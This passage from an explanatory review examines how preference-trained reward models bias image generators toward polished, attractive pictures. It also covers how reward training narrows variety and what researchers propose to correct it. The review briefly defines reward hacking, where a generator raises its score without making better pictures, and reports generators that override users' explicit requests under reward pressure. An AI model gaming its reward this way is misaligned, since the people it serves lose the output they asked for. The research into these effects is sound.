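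Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts to remove most of the style words. They did this to be fair to generators that had not learned those words, and because some prompts asked for contradictory styles. But raters who see no requested style probably rely more on their own taste.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) combines new ratings with some of this earlier data. It also compares the datasets behind the older models, including MPS, a reward model from 2024.

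| Reward model | Choices collected | Who chose | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 137,000 | Raters from an annotation company | BLIP |
| PickScore | 584,000 | 4,375 website users | CLIP |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | 57 contractors | CLIP |
| MPS | 918,000 | Recruited annotators | CLIP |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | Mostly screened raters, plus Midjourney users | Qwen2-VL |

BLIP, like CLIP, learned to match pictures with captions. Qwen2-VL is a larger model that can also answer questions about pictures.

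Reward models built from different choices don't all prefer the same pictures. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, used nine public reward models to select training examples for generators that fill in missing parts of pictures. HPSv2 favored bright light, rich detail and vivid colors, while PickScore tended to favor the opposite. However, Ma and colleagues got oversaturated pictures when they used PickScore to select outputs, so its effect may depend on the generator. Shen and colleagues got more balanced results by averaging the models' rankings, which can cancel opposite biases but not a bias that most of the models share.

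### How HPSv3 discards disagreement

Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair of images in their main new dataset. They could have used these judgments to measure where tastes differ, but they selected both raters and pairs for agreement.

Before starting work, raters had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs from a set that 20 professional artists had judged. If the pairs are independent, someone who agrees with the artists 80 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of passing, and someone who agrees 70 percent of the time has about a 24 percent chance. The test keeps out careless raters, but also some careful ones whose tastes differ from the artists'.

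The researchers then trained HPSv3 only on the newly judged pairs with a confidence of at least 95 percent. Confidence could exceed the share of raters who agreed. In one published example, it was 98 percent when eight of nine raters agreed. Still, the rule removed pairs on which people were clearly divided. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split corresponds to a score gap of 0.4 and a 95–5 split to a gap of 2.9. Training on few evenly split pairs gives a model little evidence about where the gap should be small.

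The 95 percent confidence rule covered 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs. A model trained on hand-picked examples selected another 250,000 from the HPSv2 data. The remaining 620,000 came from the ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic data and from Midjourney users' choices. These pairs did not have to meet the 95 percent rule, so HPSv3's training data included some less uniform tastes.

Its raters also had instructions to judge detail, artistry and aesthetics, not only how well a picture matched the text. As examples of high quality, the researchers added 58,000 real pictures, mostly photographs, to its training data. Another taste model, an aesthetic predictor, had placed these pictures in the top tenth of their category. The researchers had trained this predictor for the task because they found that the LAION one had "a strong preference for oil painting".

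The method worked for predicting popular choices. HPSv3 predicted 76.9 percent of choices in its own test set, compared with 65.6 percent for PickScore, and its ranking of generators correlated with people's ranking at 0.94. But predicting which picture most people prefer is different from recognizing the picture a particular user requested.

### Requests for unconventional pictures

In *Position* (2026), Guo, Qian and colleagues argue that training generators toward a universal standard of beauty narrows artistic expression. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs to request qualities that raters normally mark down, such as heavy blur, clashing colors or poor lighting. Ten generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten version.

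A vision-language model judged which picture in each pair better matched the unconventional prompt. The researchers removed ties and checked whether reward models, given the same prompt, scored the better-matching picture higher. In a separate test, they generated happy faces, edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, and described the negative emotion in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

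| Scorer | Unconventional picture | Angry face | Fearful face | Sad face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1 | 19 | 32 | 44 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5 | 70 | 64 | 88 |
| MPS | 70.6 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| ImageReward | 76.2 | 55 | 49 | 77 |
| PickScore | 85.1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| CLIP | 91.3 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| BLIP | 96.5 | 96 | 79 | 95 |

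BLIP and CLIP weren't trained on people's preferences, yet they beat all five reward models at choosing the unconventional picture. ImageReward was built from BLIP, so those two models give the closest comparison. HPSv3 was built from Qwen2-VL, so the 58-point gap between HPSv3 and BLIP doesn't measure the effect of preference training alone.

Most of the reported figures imply that the unconventional picture was the right answer in about 90% of pairs or more. Always choosing it would therefore have scored very well, which makes BLIP's score less impressive but doesn't explain why HPSv3 usually chose the other picture.

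Another weakness is that the same model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the unconventional prompts and judged the results. Its judgments agreed well with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat agreed with Qwen3-VL on 85 percent of the pairs. These checks make a large error unlikely, but PickScore and GPT-5 Chat have nearly the same accuracy, so small differences near the top of the table mean little.

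The generators varied just as much. DanceFlux is a version of the Flux generator trained further on scores from HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64 percent of cases, the picture it made from the unconventional prompt matched that prompt no better than the picture it made from the plain caption.

DanceFlux changed its pictures little when users asked for something unconventional. Its average HPSv3 score, measured against the original caption, fell by 1.1 points, compared with 3.2 for Flux Dev, the model it was derived from, and 9.4 for Google's Nano Banana. A large drop is a good sign in this test because the user had asked for a picture that most people would like less.

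Not all preference training had this effect. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore succeeded about as often as the original. PickScore was also much better than HPSv2.1 at recognizing unconventional pictures. The choice of reward model may therefore matter, although the amount and method of training also differed. Flux Krea, which its developers trained on their own taste instead of a general standard, followed unconventional prompts better than any other Flux model. It also started from a less processed version of Flux, which may have helped.

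### Sad faces and real paintings

In an example on Guo and colleagues' conference poster, HPSv3 gave a happy face 14.60, and gave versions of the same face edited to look sad, angry and fearful 12.80, 11.40 and 10.60. The happy faces in this test were original outputs and the others were edits, so editing flaws could have lowered some scores, but BLIP still recognized most of the emotions.

DanceFlux could depict happiness clearly but often failed to depict negative emotions. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 prompts in which only one word specified the emotion, and used BLIP to rate how well each face expressed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, DanceFlux averaged 0.61 for happy faces and 0.27 for angry ones, while Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for both.

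The researchers also collected 2,928 photographs from AVA whose blur, grain or extreme exposure seemed deliberate. For each, another generator made a clean picture of the same subject. Even when the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average. Because the clean pictures were also AI-generated, the gap may reflect a bias toward the look of AI-generated images as well as toward sharpness.

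About 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS dataset averaged 5.86 on HPSv3. Nine of the eleven generators in the ranking published by Ma and colleagues average higher, with Kolors highest at 10.55. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and a well-known early Matisse scored 1.73. BLIP matched the paintings with their captions almost perfectly, so a model of this kind could recognize their subjects.

The comparison with generators is rough, because the paintings and the generated pictures had different subjects and prompts. HPSv3 was also trained on few paintings, since the real pictures in its training data were mostly photographs. Whatever the reason for the low scores, a developer who uses HPSv3 to filter pictures or reward a generator would favor polished generated pictures over much of this art.

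### Attractive faces

People's choices can also introduce bias. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Afterward, everyone rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

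The researchers compared the two real photographs in each set, because differences between generators could not affect that comparison. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked about image quality. This tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. The 47 participants were divided between two instructions and five collections of faces, which left too few in each group to measure the size of the effect precisely. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

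Reward models showed a similar bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 photographs to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, such as "young", "chubby" and "attractive", producing 16,000 pictures. They correlated the strength of each edit with the picture's reward score for the prompt "a photo of a face".

| Reward model | Attribute most strongly correlated with score | Correlation for "attractive" |
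|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (negative) | 0.30 |

For MPS, "pointy nose" and "attractive" were almost equally strong correlates. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for CLIP or the LAION predictor. Since three of the four most affected reward models were built from CLIP, this suggests that the bias came from the preference data.

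The editing tool may have changed more than the named attribute, for example by also smoothing the skin when it made a face more attractive. Real photographs avoid that problem. In two collections of them, HPSv3 scores correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35, which corresponds to about 12 percent of the variation in scores. In one of the collections, attractiveness was the best single predictor among the labeled attributes.

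ImageReward was the least affected, and its instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal taste. The Pick-a-Pic website, by contrast, asked users to click the image they personally preferred. This pattern and the wording experiment suggest that better instructions could reduce the bias. But ImageReward also started from a different model and used a longer rating process, so its instructions may not fully explain the result.

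Optimizing for the reward can override an explicit request. Mannering and colleagues prompted the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions came from a separate model that had classified about 81 percent of test photographs correctly. In a smaller test with three different prompts, 61 faces changed from male to female during optimization and three changed from female to male, according to another classifier.

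### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards rank generators by asking visitors to choose between two pictures. Many convert the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of two generators, the chance that a visitor prefers A's picture is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

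Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate such a leaderboard. When they matched less attractive real faces (rated 34 on average) against more attractive generated ones (rated 68), the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67 percent of comparisons. When they matched more attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by about 12 points, which corresponds to winning 52 percent.

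The difference in attractiveness was much larger in the first case (34 points) than in the second (10 points). The researchers picked the faces to create these contrasts, and they describe the result as a possible vulnerability rather than a measurement of any existing leaderboard. Real leaderboards include many pictures without faces, which would dilute the effect.

Developers can partly correct the scores afterward. The researchers estimated how much each reward model's score rose with attractiveness and subtracted that amount. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Someone has to identify and measure a bias before correcting it this way, so the method wouldn't remove an unnoticed preference, such as one for a certain kind of lighting.

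### Pleasing defaults and explicit requests

A defender of these reward models can reply that most people want attractive pictures, so a generator should produce them by default. Someone who asks for a picture of a dog probably doesn't want it blurred. Evidence supports the claim about preferences. When Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to select from several outputs, raters preferred the selected image to an ordinary output of the same generator 71 percent of the time.

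Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences by default, but object when it ignores a user who clearly asks for something else. Their tests mostly concern such explicit requests, so evidence that people like polished pictures doesn't answer their objection. They also argue that unconventional pictures aren't necessarily flawed, because emotion, brightness and realism are artistic choices and photographers use blur deliberately.

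It seems that an image generator can have a pleasing default style and still give users control over the result. Guo and colleagues report that Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image can produce both polished and unconventional pictures. They support this with measurements for Nano Banana, but mainly with examples for GPT-Image. Both generators are closed, so it isn't clear from these results which training methods preserve this range.

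Following explicit requests wouldn't make a generator's defaults more varied. A user who asks only for "a portrait" leaves the age, expression and lighting to the generator, and training on a shared reward could make those choices more uniform. Personal reward models are one alternative. *Pick-a-Pic* recorded which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses those records to fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most choices, with 50 choices from each held out for testing. A new user has no such history, so a developer would still need a starting default.

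## Training image generators on an aesthetic reward, 2023 to 2026

A reward model affects pictures only when a developer uses its scores, most directly by training the generator on them. How much the pictures change depends on the reward and on how strongly the developer pushes the generator toward it. A short formula describes this trade-off and implies that training can make pictures more alike even if the reward model predicts people's preferences correctly.

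### Reward against distance

Developers usually want a high average reward without moving the generator far from the reference model, which is the generator as it was before reward training. A generator that moves too far can lose abilities the reward model doesn't measure. It can also learn to raise the score without making better pictures, which is called reward hacking.

Suppose the reference model produces style $i$ with share $q_i$ and the trained generator produces it with share $p_i$. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

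$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is 0 if the shares haven't changed. If style $i$ earns reward $r_i$, training tries to maximize

$$J = \sum_i p_i r_i - \beta D$$

where $\beta$ sets how heavily the developer penalizes distance. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) gives the version for current image generators, which adds up the penalty over the steps from noise to finished picture.

At the best set of shares, moving a little probability from one style to another can't increase $J$. This is true when $r_i - \beta \ln(p_i/q_i)$ is the same for every style, so

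$$p_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the shares add up to 100 percent. Training therefore multiplies each style's old share by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

When asked for a town, the generator returns 50 percent photographs, 30 percent oil paintings and 20 percent cartoons. If the three styles have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and $\beta$ is 1, the factors are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, and the new shares are 66, 24 and 10 percent. If $\beta$ is 0.25, the factors are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and the new shares are 92, 7 and 1 percent. The last two rows of the table show the results with the rewards reversed.

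| Rewards for photographs, paintings, cartoons | $\beta$ | Photographs | Oil paintings | Cartoons | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 1.4 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 33% | 32% | 35% | 3.0 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 1.8 |

The narrowing can happen even when the reward is accurate. If these are correct Bradley–Terry scores, 27 percent of people prefer the cartoon to the photograph, but with $\beta$ at 0.25 only about one picture in 150 is a cartoon. If the styles had started with equal shares and $\beta$ were 1, the generator would have produced photographs and cartoons in the ratio 73 to 27, the same as people's choices. A lower $\beta$ exaggerates the majority's preference.

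Errors in the reward determine which style becomes most common. If the first set of rewards is correct, training on a reward model that learned the second set would fill the output with cartoons, the style most people like least. Mild training on that model would make the output slightly more varied, because cartoons are the rarest style at the start. A reward that scores all three styles equally leaves their shares unchanged, however small $\beta$ is.

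*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the general solution and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option the reference model could produce keeps some probability. But if only one image in 150 is a cartoon, someone looking at a page of results will probably not see one.

The formula gives the best result for the stated objective. Real training may stop before reaching it, and a generator can't adjust each style separately because the same parameters produce all of them. So the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size.

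### From DDPO to GRPO

The animal experiment by Black and colleagues used denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). This method treats each step of removing noise as a decision and scores only the finished picture, in this case with the LAION predictor. Training then raises the probability of the decisions that led to high-scoring pictures. In the same year, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* optimized the score more directly, by calculating how a small change in the generator would change the score and adjusting the generator accordingly. It used the LAION predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore as rewards.

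Diffusion-DPO, also from 2023, needs no separate reward model. It trains the generator on pairs of pictures in which people preferred one to the other, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method developed for language models. Rearranging the solution above shows why this is possible:

$$r_i - r_j = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}\right]$$

The gap in reward between two pictures equals $\beta$ times the gap in how much more likely each has become since training began. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the generator to fit people's choices. The generator therefore acts as its own reward model, and DPO pushes it towards the majority's choice in the same way.

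Researchers often judge these methods by scores derived from data similar to the training data. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on the Pick-a-Pic choices, then compared its method with Diffusion-DPO using HPSv2 and PickScore, which was also trained on Pick-a-Pic. A higher PickScore shows that a method fits those users' choices better, which is a reasonable goal, but it does not measure variety.

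In 2025, two teams adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), another method from language models. They called their versions Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. Both work on flow-matching generators, which normally turn the same starting noise into the same picture every time. The researchers added randomness to each step so that the generator would try different results. For each prompt, it makes a group of pictures, and training compares each picture's reward with the rest of the group:

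$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes a picture more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four pictures score 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the best one has an $A_i$ of 1.41. If they score 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.32, the best one still has an $A_i$ of 1.41, so a slight but consistent preference in the reward model can influence training as much as a large one.

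*DiverseGRPO* (2025) lists many later variants that made training faster or more stable, and observes that most of them overlook mode collapse. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, attributes collapse to repeated training on reward models that favor certain styles, compositions or colors.

### Measuring what training removes

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety these methods removed. They call it "preference mode collapse" when a generator settles on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures. Their test, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts divided equally among four kinds of variety.

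Face prompts combine three ages, six ethnicities, two genders and 40 features, such as arched eyebrows. Style prompts specify one of 27 painting styles, from Rococo to minimalism. Layout prompts call for two to five instances of an everyday object, and tone prompts specify brightness, contrast or saturation.

To measure style, the researchers matched each generated picture with the closest painting in a set from WikiArt, using an embedding designed to compare artistic styles. They counted how many different paintings were matched and estimated how many would be matched with unlimited pictures. Style coverage is that estimate divided by the same estimate for real paintings held back from the set. A value of 1 means that the generated pictures cover the set as widely as real paintings do.

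The face measure is the average cosine similarity between every pair of faces, so a lower number means more variety. The layout measure is based on how little the positions of objects overlap between pictures, and the tone measure is the sum of the spreads in saturation, brightness and contrast.

All the training began with Flux Dev and used HPSv2.1 as the reward. SRPO is another reward-training method, and D2-Align is the researchers' own.

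| Generator | HPSv2.1 score | Style coverage | Similarity of faces | Variety of layout | Variety of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.280 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.348 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.391 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.259 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.251 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO raised the reward most and reduced the variety of images on every measure. Style coverage fell by 27 percent with DanceGRPO and 75 percent with Flow-GRPO.

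Twenty human evaluators also noticed the difference when they looked at 80 sets of pictures and picked the generator that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they picked Flux Dev 26.7 percent of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3 percent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent. The loss of variety is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the embeddings.

DivGenBench measures variety that the user has requested. A low score means that the generator made similar pictures when prompted for different ones, so it partly measures a failure to follow prompts. It is less informative about how much pictures would vary for a user who typed only "a portrait" several times. Prompt following also got worse on GenEval, the test of objects, numbers, colors and positions, where accuracy fell from 0.663 for Flux Dev to 0.522 with DanceGRPO and 0.517 with Flow-GRPO.

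The extra reward didn't reliably mean better pictures, either. Training on one taste model's score lowered the score from another. On Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, the successor to the LAION predictor, Flux Dev averaged 6.42, DanceGRPO 6.07 and Flow-GRPO 5.89.

### Correcting the reward

If the reward model's biases cause the collapse, removing them should restore variety. Chen and colleagues noticed that HPSv2.1 gave a high score to a glossy picture that was supposed to be minimalist. When they added "realistic" to the prompt before scoring the picture, the score fell. D2-Align replaces the added word with a learned list of numbers, $b$.

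HPSv2.1 scores a picture by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. D2-Align changes the prompt's embedding, $e$, before that comparison. Apart from a rescaling step, the change is

$$\tilde e = (e - b) + 1.5\,[(e + b) - (e - b)] = e + 2b$$

The researchers first kept the generator fixed and adjusted $b$ for 3,000 steps to give its existing pictures the highest possible score. They then kept $b$ fixed and trained the generator for 20 steps on the corrected reward. Style coverage reached 0.253, about 41 percent above Flux Dev's. In a separate test with 100 prompts, 20 evaluators chose among five pictures and preferred the D2-Align picture overall 48.2 percent of the time.

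The main table can't show that the correction caused the difference, because the amount of training also varied. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO had 300 training steps each, while SRPO and D2-Align had 20, though a step isn't the same amount of training in every method. SRPO, which didn't use the correction, also had more style coverage than Flux Dev.

A better test changed only the reward and kept DanceGRPO's other settings. With the corrected reward, style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205, face similarity fell from 0.348 to 0.278, and GenEval accuracy recovered to 0.641. These results are good evidence that the content of the reward matters, and that reward training doesn't have to remove variety that users request.

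Even this comparison leaves some doubt about why the correction worked. The corrected version scored only 0.319 on the original HPSv2.1, close to Flux Dev's 0.310, so it had moved less than ordinary DanceGRPO toward images that HPSv2.1 scores highly. Stopping ordinary DanceGRPO at 0.319 would show how much variety survives at the same score. The correction may also work partly by keeping the generator close to its starting point, because $b$ was adjusted to favor pictures that Flux Dev already made. That can't explain the whole effect, since the corrected DanceGRPO covered more styles than Flux Dev did.

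### Changing the penalty

If strong training on the reward causes narrowing, a heavier KL penalty should preserve variety, and removing the penalty should reduce it. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty, using PickScore as the reward. Without the penalty, the final PickScore was almost the same (23.41, compared with 23.31) and picture quality held up, but the pictures became much less varied.

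When the reward was for correct objects or readable text, removing the penalty instead reduced the quality of the pictures. This fits the formula, because a reward for readable text does not directly favor one style of picture, while PickScore does. However, as Chen and colleagues point out, Flow-GRPO did not measure diversity numerically.

A penalty that works for one reward may not work for another. Multiplying every reward by four has the same effect in the formula as dividing $\beta$ by four, so the right $\beta$ depends on the reward model's scale. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which complicates the choice. Chen and colleagues trained with HPSv2.1 using Flow-GRPO settings from a stable PickScore run, and the HPSv2.1 run lost three-quarters of its style coverage. They describe tuning the penalty as slow trial and error.

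*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the objective itself. Maximizing the average reward pushes a generator towards the best-scoring outcome, and the KL penalty only counteracts this. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that rare outcomes count for more. The generator would then produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the town example, without a KL penalty, that would mean 67 percent photographs, 33 percent oil paintings and no cartoons.

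The proposal requires rewards with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores don't have. Adding 1 to all three rewards wouldn't change any predicted choice between two pictures, but it would change the proportional shares to 44, 33 and 22 percent. A developer using an ordinary reward model would have to choose where to set zero, and that choice would determine how large a share the less popular styles got.

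### Adding other rewards

Developers can also combine a taste model with a reward that has different biases. CLIP, for example, rewards a match between picture and prompt, so it should favor a cubist picture when the prompt asks for cubism. Chen and colleagues repeated their tests with HPSv2.1 and CLIP together. DanceFlux, the generator that often ignored requests for unconventional pictures, was trained with this pair.

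Adding CLIP as a prompt-matching reward lowered the similarity between faces to 0.252 with DanceGRPO and 0.276 with Flow-GRPO, both slightly below Flux Dev. Style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133 with Flow-GRPO but fell from 0.130 to 0.108 with DanceGRPO, and neither reached Flux Dev's 0.179. A prompt-matching reward can therefore make faces less alike while styles remain less varied than Flux Dev's. The effect depends on the training method and probably on the weight given to each reward.

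Other researchers reward variety directly. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, DiverseGRPO raised diversity by 13 to 18 percent with no loss of quality. The diversity measure was the Vendi score, which uses the similarities between pictures to calculate the effective number of distinct pictures in a set. The survey also describes DisCo, which penalizes a generator for giving several people in one picture similar faces. DisCo doesn't try to vary style between pictures, so a developer has to specify which kind of variety to protect.

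### A separate reward for each user

A shared reward combines everyone's preferences before training begins. Training on personal rewards instead is a way to test whether combining preferences causes the narrowing. Under the formula, a personal reward narrows one user's pictures as much as a shared reward with the same gaps in reward between pictures, but it moves different users' pictures in different directions.

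Suppose half the users have the first set of rewards in the town example, half have the reverse, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The effective number of styles per person is 1.4 in the first half and 1.8 in the second. All their pictures together are 48 percent photographs, 12 percent oil paintings and 40 percent cartoons, which gives an effective number of 2.6. Training everyone's generator on the first half's rewards would lower the combined number to 1.4. Spotify's experiment with personalized podcasts had a similar result.

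*Personalize at Test Time* builds a reward for each person by learning how much weight to give five existing measures: CLIP, the LAION predictor, HPS, PickScore and a measure of how colorful a picture is. In an experiment with simulated users, different weights produced different styles from the same prompt. But the method can only recombine what those five measures capture, so someone who likes a style that all of them score low would need a different kind of reward.

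*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) starts from a few pairs of pictures and the user's favorite from each pair. A model infers the user's criteria, puts them into words, and applies them to new pictures. It needs no further training for each user, which could make personal rewards practical for people who have made only a handful of choices.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) tested its reward model, PAM∃LA, on people whose ratings it had not been trained on. PAM∃LA predicted both their individual ratings and the whole group's average ratings better than HPSv3 did. The test users came from the same dataset as the training users, which favors PAM∃LA, but the result still suggests that developers can model individual taste without losing accuracy about the group. Using PAM∃LA to improve prompts produced more natural pictures than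 using shared reward models, without reward hacking.

These experiments show that a generator can follow different tastes, but not yet how varied the pictures become when many people use personal rewards for a long time. A system that learns from a person's early choices could also keep that person choosing similar pictures, as retrained recommenders may do.

### Krea's deliberate taste

In 2025, Krea, which makes AI tools for artists and designers, chose to train on a single taste. It worked with Black Forest Labs (BFL), the developer of Flux, on a generator without the shiny, oversaturated "AI look". The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's reasoning. Krea considered large and varied data helpful for goals with a right answer, such as accurate anatomy or readable text, but found that mixing tastes was "almost adversarial" for aesthetics.

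Krea gave the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A model trained on both users' choices would produce images that neither liked much. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of Krea's account, lists simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and similar color grading as signs of this compromise. Krea instead trained on a clear artistic direction and found that fewer than a million carefully chosen examples were enough.

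The formula shows when averaging would produce such a compromise. Suppose the generator initially produces three styles equally often, and the two users give them these rewards.

| Style | First user | Second user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photography | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Minimalist drawing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Soft, symmetrical picture | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If $\beta$ is 0.025, training on the average makes 96 percent of the pictures soft and symmetrical, although that style is nobody's favorite. Training on either user's rewards alone would produce almost nothing but that user's favorite. But if both users gave the soft picture a reward of 0.4, training on the average would produce less than 1 percent of it and split the rest equally between photographs and drawings. Averaging therefore produces bland pictures only when people with different tastes find the same compromise fairly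 acceptable. That seems likely for polished pictures, which few people strongly dislike.

Krea's success is weaker evidence about the cause. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announcement reports that the generator was on par with a leading closed version of Flux in people's preferences. Both that result and the generator's success with unconventional prompts could partly come from its less processed starting version or from Krea's decision not to rely on standard aesthetic scorers. Krea described one such scorer, the LAION predictor, as biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. A fairer test of averaging would be to train two copies of the same starting generator, one on a single person's choices and the other on an equal number of choices from many people.

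In an informal comparison, the blog post's writer had a language model describe three photographs, then gave the descriptions to Krea's generator and OpenAI's. OpenAI's followed the details more closely, while Krea's pictures looked less glossy. The writer preferred Krea's results. The comparison illustrates the difference in style but provides little evidence about variety.

By 2026, Krea had changed its aim and said it wanted "unopinionated" tools. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, argues that many systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics and that users need to explore several visual directions. Krea's users can supply pictures as style references, mix them, adjust their influence, and choose how much the pictures in a batch should vary.

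To preserve variety, Lee and colleagues excluded AI-generated pictures from the first, broad stage of training and used aesthetic scores to remove only extremely poor pictures. They also prioritized pictures of rarely mentioned subjects.

Krea 2 started from a broad collection of images, but its later training still rewarded a shared taste. A small group of annotators, all working in house, chose between pictures, and Krea trained a general aesthetic model on their choices. That model provided one of four rewards. The others were for following the prompt, rendering readable text and avoiding visible errors.

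Lee and colleagues also ran into a problem with DPO, which is meant to make the preferred picture more likely than the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Training often made both pictures less likely, and the gap between them grew only because the rejected one's likelihood fell faster. The generator drifted from what it had learned earlier and produced visible flaws, so the team added another term to limit the drift.

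The report's clearest evidence about rewards and variety comes from Krea's prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed one. Such a model can learn to add the same safe, high-scoring style to every request when it is trained to improve the resulting pictures. Krea prevented this with an extra reward for visual differences among pictures made from the same prompt. When the team gradually reduced this reward, the pictures quickly became less varied, so the team kept it throughout training.

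This is close to a causal experiment, because the team varied one reward and kept the rest of the system fixed. It suggests that the other rewards still encouraged sameness and that the diversity reward had only been counteracting them. It also shows that the text added to a prompt can make images more alike, even if the image generator can produce more varied ones. Lee and colleagues give no figures for the effect, so its size is unknown.

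### One taste per generator, several generators

Training on a strong single taste can make one generator less varied and still add variety to the market. In the example of fashion photographs and minimalist drawings, if two developers both train on the average, each generator produces about 96 percent soft pictures and has an effective number of 1.2, as do the two together. If one developer trains on the first user's taste and the other on the second's, each generator has an effective number of 1, but together they have 2, and the user who likes drawings also gets drawings.

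The gain depends on how many people use each generator and on how much developers' tastes differ. If nine out of ten pictures come from the photography generator, the effective number across the market is about 1.4. If several companies that reject the glossy look all chose grainy film photography, the market would become more varied only until the new look replaced the old one. Krea's generator began as a version of Flux, so even a developer with its own taste may inherit much from a generator that others use.

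Competition could encourage developers and users to differ. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) models people who use AI to make work that competes for attention. When the market rewards novelty, competition reduces homogenization, because anyone who produces the most common answer shares the audience with everyone who chose it. A tool that does best with little competition may do worse with a lot of it. The theoretical results held when language models played a competitive word game.

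A word game can penalize a duplicate answer immediately, but some people who buy pictures want novelty and others want a dependable result. Krea advertises its newest model, Krea 3, for editing product pictures at scale while changing only what the user asks for. The competition model therefore applies better to artists trying to stand out than to a shop that needs a thousand consistent photographs. A reward based on average preferences may suit the shop well.

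Personal rewards and style references can also combine different tastes within a single generator. They could add more variety than a few opinionated generators, because the number of developers would no longer limit the number of tastes. But people have to use them, and the 2025 blog post predicted that only a small group of enthusiasts and professionals would put in the effort needed to avoid the default look. Everyone else's pictures would still depend on the starting taste a developer had chosen.

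## Language models trained on ratings, 2022 to 2026

Developers filter the text that language models learn from, then train the models to produce answers that score well. Many text filters learn from a list of approved sources or from another model's judgments, and few learn from people's ratings. The second step is closer to the training of picture generators, because it usually starts with people choosing between two answers.

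### Filters for text

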